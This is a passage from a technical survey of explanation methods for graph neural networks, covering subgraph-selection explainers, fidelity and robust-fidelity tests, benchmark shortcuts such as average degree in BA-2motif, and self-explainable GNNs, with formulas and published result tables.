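Chen and colleagues want units that keep cooperating edges together, and use the nitro group as their example. A group that contains just a nitro group stays whole, because its ratio is 2/3 and dividing it into a pair and a single atom gives 1/2 + 0. But the rule cuts a group that contains just a six-carbon ring in half, because its ratio is 1 and dividing it into two chains of three gives 2/3 + 2/3. Rings are the other structure that chemists most often look for in these molecules.

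SeeExplainer needs fewer than a hundred network runs for an average molecule in Mutagenicity. The running time that Chen and colleagues derive covers the grouping but not these runs. SeeExplainer also deletes only one unit at a time. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the label, deleting one changes almost nothing, and SeeExplainer may report neither.

Chen and colleagues compared methods on ten datasets of whole graphs. Their measure is the effect of removing the explanation minus the effect of keeping only the explanation, in per cent. These are the results for GCNs on Mutagenicity and on NCI1, a set of compounds tested against cancer cells:

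| Method | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|
| SeeExplainer | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| EiG-Search | 57.7 | 57.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 12.7 | 3.6 |
| PGExplainer | 1.3 | 4.0 |

EiG-Search scores each edge separately and builds a subgraph from the highest-scoring ones. The paper on edge gradients proves that, with the usual settings, this score is the effect of deleting the edge.

SeeExplainer came first on all ten datasets, for both GCNs and GINs, but the comparison may not be fair. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over five size limits. SeeExplainer has no size setting, so it returned the same subgraph every time, while the other methods had to meet each limit. A larger subgraph has an advantage on this measure, since reporting the whole graph would make the keep-only effect zero. The results don't include the size of SeeExplainer's subgraphs, so it's unclear how much of its lead comes from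 better selection. The paper presents SeeExplainer's near-zero variation across size limits as stability, but the results barely vary because SeeExplainer ignores the limit.

### Selecting edges by their interactions

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, score a subgraph by how much its edges achieve together. For two players $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

$$B_{ij} = \phi_{[ij]} - \phi_{i \text{ without } j} - \phi_{j \text{ without } i},$$

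where $\phi_{[ij]}$ is the Shapley value of the two as one player. Using the nodes of the triangle as players, the pair {a, b} gets 5 − 0 − 0 = 5. The pair {a, c} gets 3.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 0, which correctly shows that a and c don't interact. This fixes the main drawback of SubgraphX's score.

GISExplainer then adds up the absolute interactions of every group of two or more edges in the subgraph. It uses absolute values so that groups that lower the prediction also count. However, because the groups overlap, the sum counts the same interaction repeatedly. With three players, the natural extension of the formula subtracts each player's value without the other two, so the whole triangle has an interaction of 6 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 5. The total for {a, b, c} is then 10, double the total for {a, b}, although c does not interact with a or b.

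The search is greedy. It starts at a target node, adds the adjacent edge that raises the total most, continues from the node at the other end of that edge, and stops when the total falls or no edges are left. A single edge has no interactions, so every possible first edge scores 0 and the score can't be used to choose among them. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the search can end in a local optimum.

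Xian and colleagues tested GISExplainer only on node labels, using 20 nodes per dataset. On Cora, removing its explanation lowered the probability of the predicted class of a two-layer GCN by 18 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next-best method and 9 for SubgraphX. On the synthetic BA-Shapes dataset, the drop was 85 points, compared with 83 for the next-best method, and GISExplainer's subgraphs were much smaller. The method is slow because the number of groups to check can double with every edge. Skipping disconnected groups cut the average time for an explanation on Cora from 48,242 seconds to 3,154. Explaining a graph label would be harder, because there is no target node to start from and the search could cover the whole graph.

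### When a class depends on two distant parts

Suppose a molecule is a chain of seven atoms, and the output is 1 if atom 1 has one feature and atom 7 has another, and 0 otherwise. The true explanation has two atoms, but the smallest connected subgraph that contains them has all seven. If subgraphs are limited to six atoms or fewer, no connected subgraph can produce an output of 1.

SubgraphX handles this case badly. In a three-layer network, it samples only nodes within three steps of the candidate and sets the features of all other nodes to zero. With a limit of three nodes, no candidate that contains atom 1 is close enough to atom 7, so atom 7's features are zero in every sample and the candidate's value is 0. Every other allowed candidate also gets 0, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Removing an atom from the middle of the chain makes things worse, because SubgraphX then discards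 one end completely.

Yuan and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that a subgraph mostly interacts with nodes within $L$ steps. This argument is doubtful for graph classification, because two nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can both affect a node halfway between them, and the classifier after the readout can combine evidence from nodes any distance apart.

Some methods build connectedness into the score itself. *GStarX* (2022) gives disconnected sets zero weight, on the assumption that separate pieces are independent graphs that shouldn't interact. Bui and colleagues use the Myerson value, a version of the Shapley value in which a disconnected set's score is the sum of the network's outputs on its separate pieces. This avoids running the network on disconnected fragments, but it can give credit to the wrong nodes. In a three-atom version of the chain, with the two required features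 at the ends, the Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, while the Myerson values are 1/3 each, because the ends count as cooperating only when the middle atom joins them. The middle atom gets credit for connecting the ends, even if the network combines them only in the readout.

MAGE, a method by Bui and colleagues, allows an explanation to have several pieces. It estimates the interaction between every pair of nodes, then looks for up to $m$ separate connected subgraphs, with at most $M$ nodes in total, that have the strongest interactions inside them. On the three-atom chain, each pair has an interaction of 1/3. Reporting the two ends as separate pieces scores 0, since neither piece contains a pair, while reporting one end with the middle atom scores 1/3. MAGE can therefore report two distant parts if each has strong interactions of its own, but its score leaves out interactions between them.

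In practice this may often be enough. On molecules with several nitro or NH₂ groups, MAGE separated and identified the groups perfectly, scoring 1.000 on a measure where chance is about 0, while SubgraphX scored 0.595. On synthetic graphs with more than one planted motif, MAGE scored 0.998 and SubgraphX 0.494. But Bui and colleagues took the number of pieces and nodes from the ground-truth explanations, for both MAGE and its competitors, and a user with an unfamiliar dataset doesn't have this information.

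Requiring connected pieces hardly improved MAGE's selection on BA-2motif, even though the correct answer there is a single connected motif. The F1 score for finding the motif was 0.854 without the requirement and 0.858 with it. Replacing the Myerson-based interactions with Shapley-based ones lowered the score to 0.709.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Graph Segmentation and Contrastive Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Wang, Guo and colleagues compared five methods using subgraphs of equal size, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Each method kept the same fixed share of a graph's edges, and its score was how often the network gave the resulting subgraph the same label as the full graph.

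| Method | Mutagenicity, half the edges | Mutagenicity, 90% | NCI1, half the edges | NCI1, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSCExplainer | 75.1% | 87.2% | 70.6% | 84.5% |
| OrphicX | 71.4% | 83.2% | 66.9% | 85.4% |
| Gem | 66.4% | 81.8% | 61.8% | 83.9% |
| GNNExplainer | 65.0% | 78.3% | 64.2% | 81.8% |
| PGExplainer | 59.3% | 74.7% | 57.7% | 71.0% |

GSCExplainer is Wang and colleagues' own method. Like PGExplainer, it trains a network to rank edges, but it also learns by comparing graphs with edges removed inside the explanation to graphs with edges removed outside it. OrphicX and Gem are earlier methods that learn explanations from estimates of cause and effect. GSCExplainer's lead is partly a result of its training, which rewards subgraphs that lead the classifier to the correct class, and the test measures something close to that.

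The low numbers in the 90% columns are more surprising than the ranking. When GNNExplainer discarded the tenth of the edges it considered least important, the label still changed for more than a fifth of the molecules in Mutagenicity. Either the method ranked the edges badly or the network is sensitive to losing almost any edge. Discarding edges at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

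GNNExplainer outperformed PGExplainer at every size in this comparison. Chen and colleagues found the same order for GCNs on Mutagenicity but the reverse for GINs (5.5 for GNNExplainer against 7.8 for PGExplainer), and Feng and colleagues had earlier found PGExplainer more accurate on the same molecules, so there is no stable ranking of the two. Neither recent comparison of graph labels includes SubgraphX, so the evidence that it outperforms the learned masks comes from older experiments.

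In the node-label tests by Nerini and colleagues, GNNExplainer ranked features much better than edges, and came close to the best gradient methods (0.90 against 0.94). But it took 87 times as long as Input×Gradient, which needs no search or mask.

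## Testing a chosen subgraph by removing it or keeping only it

A search returns the subgraph with the highest score, but a high score may reveal little about the network. To check a selected subgraph, researchers run the network again, once on only the subgraph and once on the rest of the graph. Neither run requires people to supply a correct explanation, so the check meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition for a test of faithfulness.

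### The formulas and their names

Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to the class it predicted for the graph $G$. Let $S$ be the selected subgraph and $G \setminus S$ the graph without it. For $N$ graphs, the removal test and the keep-only test measure

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big].$$

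In *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a subgraph passes the removal test if $\mathrm{Fid}^+$ is high, which means the network needed it for the prediction, and the keep-only test if $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ is near zero, which means the subgraph was enough by itself.

The whole graph passes both tests, because keeping everything changes nothing and removing everything leaves nothing. Papers therefore usually report sparsity as well, the average share of edges left out of the explanation:

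$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\right).$$

Other papers use the same names differently:

- *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes "fidelity+" by adding elements to an empty input, most important first, and "fidelity−" by removing edges. This nearly swaps the two names.
- Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, call fidelity+ "sufficiency", although a high value in the formula above indicates necessity.
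- *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fidelity" alone for how closely the prediction for the subgraph matches the original, so a higher value is better.
- *BAGEL* describes work in which "sparsity" is the fraction of features selected, so a lower value means a smaller explanation.

Some papers count changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability. If removing a subgraph lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the formula above gives 0.40, but the label stays the same, so a count of changed labels gives 0.

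### When the two tests disagree

Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, A and B. One feature in the network's final layer is 1 at the nitrogen atom of any intact nitro group and 0 at every other atom, and the output is the maximum of this feature over all atoms.

| Selected subgraph | Output for it alone | Output without it | Keep-only test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
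| B | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | Pass | Pass |

Suppose a molecule contains two groups, A and B, that each score 1, and the network uses a max readout. Removing A has no effect because B still supplies the maximum, so a removal effect near zero is poor evidence that the network ignored a subgraph. Selecting both groups passes both the removal and keep-only tests, but hides the fact that either group would have been enough. With a sum readout, the whole molecule scores 2, and keeping or removing one group leaves 1, so either test halves the output.

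The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which needs both a nitrogen and an oxygen atom, gives the opposite result. The nitrogen passes the removal test but fails the keep-only test, because the output is 0 whichever atom is missing.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found both kinds of disagreement in trained GCNs. They selected 2,301 molecules, with an average of 32.5 edges, from the Mutagenicity dataset so that every mutagenic one contained a nitro group on a carbon ring and none of the others did.

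| Method | Edges selected | Label stays when only these remain | Label changes when these are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15 | 97.4% | 71.8% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.7 | 7.5% | 96.3% |
| Gem | 15 | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| CF² | 15.0 | 100% | 97.4% |

CF-GNNExplainer looks for a small deletion that changes the label. Deleting a few edges is enough to break the nitro group and its ring, but those edges alone rarely reproduce the label. GNNExplainer optimises for keeping the label, so it tends to include edges the network doesn't need. CF², Tan and colleagues' own method, learns a mask with separate penalties for failing the removal test and the keep-only test, so its good results on those two tests are unsurprising.

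### How the test changes the running example

There are several ways to remove nodes 1 and 2 from the three-node path. The full path scores 2.97.

| Operation | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nodes 1 and 2, recompute $\Lambda$ | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| Keep nodes 1 and 2, use the old weights | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Set the feature of node 3 to zero | 2.05 | 0.92 |
| Delete nodes 1 and 2, recompute $\Lambda$ | 1.00 | 1.97 |
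| Delete nodes 1 and 2, use the old weights | 0.25 | 2.72 |
| Set the features of nodes 1 and 2 to zero | 0.92 | 2.05 |

Normalising by degree accounts for the difference between 2.00 and the pair's subgraph relevance of 1.37. Removing node 3 lowers node 2's degree from 3 to 2. This raises node 2's self-loop weight from 1/3 to 1/2 and the weight of its edge to node 1 from 0.41 to 0.50. Similarly, node 3 alone has a self-loop weight of 1 instead of 1/2, so it outputs 1.00 instead of 0.25.

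When the features of nodes 1 and 2 are zero, node 3's feature can still travel to node 2 and back, so the output is 0.92 instead of 0.25. The drops of 2.05 and 2.72 equal the pair's LRP node scores and its presence score, respectively, though in a trained network they would match only approximately.

Tests that delete edges but keep all the nodes give different results again. If the explanation is the edge between nodes 1 and 2, the keep-only test leaves that edge and an isolated node 3, while the removal test leaves the other edge and an isolated node 1. The output is 3.00 in both cases. With a mean readout, keeping the pair and deleting it both give 1.00, compared with 0.99 for the whole path. A published fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what was deleted and whether the weights were recomputed.

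### Graphs unlike the training data

A more serious problem is that cut graphs look nothing like the graphs the network learned from. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the nitro group in MUTAG, where the explanation has only two edges but the network trained on whole molecules. Training did not prepare the network for such a small fragment, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the missing part was important.

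Setting features to zero can produce inputs that are just as unlike the training data. Every node in BA-2motif has the same nonzero feature, so a network trained on that dataset has never processed a node with its feature set to zero.

In Tan and colleagues' tests on NCI1, removing the selected edges changed the network's label for 92% to 100% of graphs, whichever of four methods had selected them. Their paper reports no comparison with random removal, so the network may change its label after losing almost any large set of edges.

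Zheng and colleagues start from a definition that avoids fragments. An explanation is good if it is small and, among graphs that contain it, the rest of the graph provides almost no further information about the predicted label. In symbols, the mutual information

$$I\big(\hat Y;\, G \mid S \subseteq G\big)$$

should be close to zero, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted label. This definition averages over whole graphs, so the network never has to process $S$ in isolation. It is also impossible to compute in practice, because there are too many possible graphs. The keep-only and removal tests serve as substitutes.

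Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference $\mathrm{Fid}^+ - \mathrm{Fid}^-$ correctly ranks a simple family of explanations in an ideal case, where every graph with a given number of nodes can occur, edges appear independently, and the classifier checks exactly for one motif. Cutting a graph in this case always leaves one that could occur in the data. Molecules satisfy none of the three conditions.

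### Removing only some of the edges

Zheng and colleagues' repair, robust fidelity, keeps the altered graphs close to the original. Its removal test deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of only 0.1. Its keep-only test retains the whole explanation and each remaining edge with a probability of 0.9. Both average the change in output over 50 random samples. If $E_\alpha$ keeps each edge with probability $\alpha$, the measures are

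$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1}^+ = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G - E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2}^- = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(S + E_{\alpha_2}(G - S))\big].$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives back the ordinary tests.

To compare the measures, Zheng and colleagues damaged the known motif by deleting some of its edges and adding unrelated ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edits separating the damaged version from the original. A perfect removal test would have a correlation of −1, and a perfect keep-only test would have a correlation of +1.

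| Network and dataset | Removal | Robust removal | Keep-only | Robust keep-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2motif | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2motif | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

For the GCN on MUTAG, the ordinary removal test was nearly useless for ranking explanations, and the ordinary keep-only test tended to favour worse ones. Robust fidelity ranked them perfectly, but this is easier than it sounds because each correlation covers only six levels of damage. The comparison also judges explanations by their distance from the motif, which measures plausibility. If the GCN had relied on something other than the motif, a perfect correlation would count against robust fidelity.

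Robust fidelity failed for a GIN on Tree-Grid, a node-label dataset, where the correlations had the wrong sign (1.00 for removal and −0.99 for keep-only). Zheng and colleagues suspect that this GIN generalises poorly on node tasks. They also acknowledge that their measures favour the whole graph if nothing limits the explanation's size.

Small removals often leave the chosen subgraph intact. With a removal probability of 0.1, a nitro group with two edges keeps both in 81% of samples, so most samples don't show what happens when the group is broken. For the molecule with two nitro groups, the robust test breaks both in only 3.6% of samples, assuming that losing one edge is enough to break a group. The removal effect under this test would be about 0.04 for the pair, compared with 0.19 for a molecule with a single group. Full removal gives an effect of 1 in both cases.

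In a follow-up, *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out two remaining faults. Some networks are unreliable even when only a small part of the input is removed, and removing a fixed share of a large explanation can still remove much of the input. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a chosen share of the input. The test uses this copy and never removes more than that share. With a limit of 10%, a molecule with 30 edges would lose at most three.

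An earlier method, ROAR, retrains the network for each explanation method, on inputs with the selected parts removed. If an explanation method always selects nitro groups in mutagenic molecules, the retrained network can learn to predict mutagenicity from the gaps they leave. Fine-tuning on random masks avoids this problem, and one fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explanation method.

The experiments in *F-Fidelity* cover images, time series and text, but not graphs. The fine-tuned copy may also use different evidence from the original network. Training with missing parts favors a network that can classify from whatever evidence remains, so the copy could learn to use both nitro groups even if the original used only one, and the test might not reveal the difference.

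*GInX-Eval* (2023), which also relies on removal and fine-tuning, evaluates three useful controls alongside the explanation methods: the annotated motif, random edge scores, and the annotation with its scores inverted. If the network uses the motif, a sound test should rank the controls in that order.

### Replacing information instead of deleting it

Another way to avoid strange graphs is to keep every edge and replace the node features. *Zorro* (2021) does this with a measure called RDT-Fidelity, which *BAGEL* defines as the expected prediction score over all possible values of the features outside the explanation. The degrees stay the same, so the problem with $\Lambda$ disappears. But the measure tests only features, not structure. On BA-2motif only one feature value ever occurs, so drawing replacements from the dataset would change nothing and every explanation would pass.

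In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead replace the messages, which are the vectors that nodes pass along edges in each layer. They argue that the usual mask, which multiplies a message by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, both removes information and shrinks the message's values. In the running example, multiplying every entry of $\Lambda$ by 1/2 shrinks the output from 2.97 to 0.74 without changing any edge's importance relative to the others. A third layer would halve the output again.

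They prove a bound on this shrinkage, show that it grows with depth, and observe it in both GCNs and GINs. Recomputing $\Lambda$ after a deletion can offset some of the shrinkage, as it did when the pair alone scored 2.00 instead of 1.37. In a network with negative weights, masking can also increase the next layer's value by suppressing one of two messages that cancel.

NICE mixes each message $m$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same length:

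$$m' = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1 - \rho}\,\epsilon.$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and only noise remains at $\rho = 0$. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so $m'$ has the same average squared length as $m$ for every $\rho$.

Luo, Yin and colleagues compared masking and noise as ways of altering messages on two tasks about rings in molecules. They altered the messages outside either the annotated motif or a random selection of the same size, and measured how much the prediction worsened.

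| Task | Explanation kept | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Annotated | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Annotated | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise damaged the prediction far less than masking did (79% less on average for the annotated motifs). The paper presents this as an improvement, and the result does show that much of the damage came from the masking itself. But under noise, the random selections preserved the prediction about as well as the annotated ones, and a test that barely changes the prediction can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Noise may be too mild on these tasks, or the network may not depend on the annotated edges.

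The rest of NICE is an explanation method that learns which messages to restore so that the prediction recovers, then scores each edge by its contribution to the recovery. In experiments with GINs on eight molecular datasets, its edge scores had the highest AUC against the annotations. The lead was small on Mutagenicity (0.871 against 0.856 for PGExplainer) and large on Rings-Max (0.842 against 0.707 for the next best). These results are evidence that the explanations are plausible, and they suggest that noise is a useful training signal even if it makes a weak test.

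### Scoring explanations by generalisation

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes a very different check. If an explanation identifies the true cause of a label, a network that concentrates on it should also work on unfamiliar graphs. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) measures this in four steps:

1. Run an explanation method on many graphs and find the connected subgraph that appears most often in its explanations.
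2. Mark every occurrence of that subgraph in the positive graphs as relevant and all other nodes as irrelevant.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the gradients of the irrelevant nodes, so that it learns to ignore them.
4. Test it on graphs that differ systematically from its training data, such as heavier molecules, and calculate the percentage gain in accuracy over a network trained without the penalty.

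$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $P$ is the balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. An increase from 0.80 to 0.84 would be an EGS of 5%.

The study trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. On MUTAG, the EGS ranged from 2.7% to 10.4% across four divisions by molecular weight when the explanations were the annotated motifs and the networks were graph attention networks (GATs), which learn a weight for each edge. Most explanation methods gave smaller gains, and Input×Gradient made the network worse on two of the four divisions. However, each published score is the highest from several shifted test sets, which favours positive results.

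Reducing all of a method's explanations to one common subgraph also loses a lot of information. On a synthetic dataset of planted triangles, that subgraph was often a three-node path, which occurs nearly everywhere. The procedure then marked every node as relevant, so there was nothing to penalize and many methods scored 0. With GINs, even the annotated motifs produced some negative scores on a molecular dataset.

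EGS mainly tests whether an explanation fits the data. A network may have learned a shortcut, such as associating large molecules with mutagenicity. A faithful explanation would point to the shortcut and should get a low EGS, while an unfaithful one that pointed to the nitro group could get a high EGS. This scoring might suit a chemist looking for the cause of mutagenicity, but not a developer trying to find out what went wrong in the network.

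### A set of ten measures

Proszewska and Siddharth doubt that one number can summarise an explanation, and propose a framework of ten measures called AIM. Five of them evaluate explanations of single predictions without annotated answers. Sufficiency is how often the label stays the same across sampled subgraphs that contain the explanation. Necessity is how often the label changes across sampled subgraphs that lack it. The remaining three measure whether an explanation is stable under small changes to nodes, small changes to edges, and a second run of the method. The other five measures compare explanations with annotated answers or assess the general patterns that some networks learn.

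The sampling makes small random edits, following Zheng and colleagues. Proszewska and Siddharth list 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency, and by their count only two accounted for how unusual cut graphs are. They count labels instead of probabilities so that scores can be compared between networks.

They leave out sparsity because it rewards short explanations even when they omit something important. Their formula for necessity, as written, already discourages very large explanations, because it counts a sample as lacking the explanation if any part is missing. If the explanation were the whole molecule, a sample missing one irrelevant atom would probably keep its label and lower the score. But the same rule penalises the correct answer for the molecule with two nitro groups, because a sample that has lost only group A lacks part of the pair and still keeps its label.

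Explanations often changed between runs, especially on real datasets. Networks designed to be interpretable matched the annotated motifs no better overall than a GIN with an ordinary explanation method. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that, for networks that select a subgraph before predicting, most faithfulness measures can fail to detect explanations unrelated to the prediction.

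On BA-2motif, the GIN classified 99.6% of graphs correctly, but its explanations had an average overlap of only 0.51 with the planted motifs, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was this low even though Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off for the explanations to maximise it. Either the explanation method missed part of the motif or the network didn't use all of it.

### Planted motifs and shortcuts

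In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found a way to classify BA-2motif without recognising either motif. The planted house has one more edge than the planted cycle. The average degree is exactly 2 in every graph with a cycle and 2.08 in every graph with a house. A network can therefore label every graph correctly by measuring its average degree. They treated the nodes with a degree above 3 as the correct explanation for that rule.

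They trained three kinds of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy, and compared CAM explanations with both answer keys. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Match with planted motif | Match with high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Graph convolution (GC) | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The echo state network, which repeats one layer with untrained weights, evidently used the degrees. If only the planted motif counted as correct in the benchmark, CAM would have scored lower for a correct explanation. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input, scored 1.00 for the motif and 0.41 for the degrees on the GIN, so the GIN probably did use the motif. For the GC network, both explanation methods matched the high-degree nodes better on this dataset, which suggests that it did not use the motif,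 although Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that it did.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, had already warned that such benchmarks measure the wrong thing when a network relies on some other correlation in the data. The problem is worse for inaccurate networks, which can't be following the intended rule consistently. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists accuracies from 0.48 to 1.00 for networks that earlier papers explained.

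Even a network that uses the motif may not need all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several node types in a node-classification task, a square or a triangle from the planted house gave the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. An explanation that selects only the triangle would lose points for omitting the rest of the house, even though the network may not need it.

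Annotations of real molecules are less certain still. Tan and colleagues object to counting NH₂ groups as a cause of mutagenicity in this kind of data. Enzymes must activate these groups before they become fully mutagenic, and the original MUTAG data came from experiments without this activation. A nitro group on a carbon ring is a better indicator, but only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules in Mutagenicity contain one. For the other 81%, a network must be using something outside this annotation.

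Controlled data can still be useful. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* recommends searching for the smallest pattern that reliably produces the trained network's prediction and treating it as the correct explanation. *Zorro* describes the lack of true explanations as a dilemma with no clear solution, so it uses planted motifs alongside other tests. Tan and colleagues found that their combined keep-only and removal score ranked four methods in the same order as the planted or annotated answers on three datasets. With so few methods, a perfect match on one dataset would happen by chance one time in 24, so agreement on all three is encouraging.

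It also helps to test on data that rule out shortcuts such as average degree. In Fontanesi and colleagues' HouseColors dataset, the label depends on whether the planted houses are green or blue. Average degrees range from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes, so they can't separate the labels. CAM and Integrated Gradients matched the planted houses with scores of at least 0.947 for all three networks, which is strong evidence that the networks used the houses. GNNExplainer scored 0.517 for the GIN on the same task, and in this case the low score does count against the explanation method.

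## Networks that select a subgraph before they predict

The explanation methods described so far work on a network that someone has already trained, and a separate test then has to check whether the selected subgraph matters to that network. A self-explainable network selects a subgraph first and computes its prediction from that selection. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, describe the design as two networks in sequence:

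$$f(G) = g(q(G)).$$

The extractor $q$ turns the graph into a subgraph, and the classifier $g$ turns the subgraph into a label.

### An edge scorer, a mask and a penalty

In a typical design, the extractor is a graph network that computes features for every node. A small network then converts the features of each edge's two nodes into a score $p_e$ between 0 and 1. The classifier is another graph network, which multiplies the message along each edge by that edge's score. PGExplainer scores edges in much the same way but leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas this design trains the scorer and the classifier together.

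If training only reduced classification errors, the network could keep every edge. The training objective therefore includes a penalty. SMGNN, which Azzolin and colleagues introduced, penalises size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMGNN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} p_e.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, which for one graph is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The sum is the total score of all edges, $|E|$ is the number of edges, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a graph with 25 edges and $\beta = 1$, dropping an edge lowers the penalty by 0.04. If dropping two edges lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.90, the cross-entropy rises by 0.054 but the penalty falls by 0.08, so the total loss still decreases.

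GSAT (graph stochastic attention) penalises information instead. It treats $p_e$ as the probability of keeping an edge and penalises the distance between this probability and a fixed value $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GSAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_{e \in E}\left[p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\right].$$

With $r = 0.7$, the penalty for an edge is 0 at a score of 0.7, 0.36 at a score of 1 and 1.20 at a score of 0. An edge that the classifier doesn't need therefore settles near 0.7, not near 0, and still passes most of its message. This is probably why Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, measured an explanation size of 74% for GSAT on BA-2motif, where the planted motif has only about a fifth of the edges.

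### Are the explanations faithful by design?

The argument for these networks is that the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, so nothing else can affect the label. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested this on four datasets in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* GISST, an older relative of SMGNN, penalises the size of the selection. ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN compare the graph with learned prototypes, which are typical examples of each class, and report the parts that match.

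The table shows how often a prediction changed between right and wrong when the network received only its own explanation. The figures in brackets are for random subgraphs of the same size. BBBP contains 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. In the synthetic BaMS dataset, the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three motifs.

| Network | BBBP | MUTAG | BA-2motif | BaMS |
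|---|---|---|---|---|
| GISST | 0.29 (0.21) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.14 (0.32) | 0.20 (0.27) |
| PIGNN+P | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.26 (0.59) | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.54 (0.54) |
| PIGNN+T | 0.14 (0.22) | 0.40 (0.51) | 0.21 (0.57) | 0.46 (0.56) |
| ProtGNN | 0.14 (0.23) | 0.10 (0.18) | – | – |

Christiansen and colleagues left out ProtGNN on the synthetic datasets because it classified them poorly. PIGNN+P has the best score in the table on BBBP and the worst on BA-2motif, even though it classified every BA-2motif graph correctly. The explanations beat random subgraphs in 11 of 14 comparisons on this test, but in only 7 of 14 on the test that removed them from the graph. By Christiansen and colleagues' own definitions, these results suggest that the networks are better at finding sufficient subgraphs than necessary ones, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

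If the classifier really used only the selected subgraph, keeping that subgraph should change very little. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, identify four ways for the rest of the graph to affect the label:

- Unselected edges have small scores instead of zero, so they still carry messages.
- The readout includes every node, even those outside the selection.
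- The classifier starts from the extractor's node features, which already contain information from neighbouring nodes, instead of the original features.
- Some layers combine nodes that are far apart in the graph.

GSAT, GISST and a third network, RAGE, all had the first two leaks. Azzolin and colleagues closed them and measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines a keep-only test with a removal test. Restricting the readout to the selection raised GSAT's score from 27 to 33 on BBBP and from 60 to 65 on a synthetic dataset, but it lowered RAGE's score on that synthetic dataset from 63 to 55. Forcing unselected edges to exactly zero raised RAGE's score on BBBP from 33 to 46. The same change lowered GSAT's accuracy on another synthetic dataset from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient training works poorly with exact zeros. No version of the three networks scored above 66 on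 any dataset.

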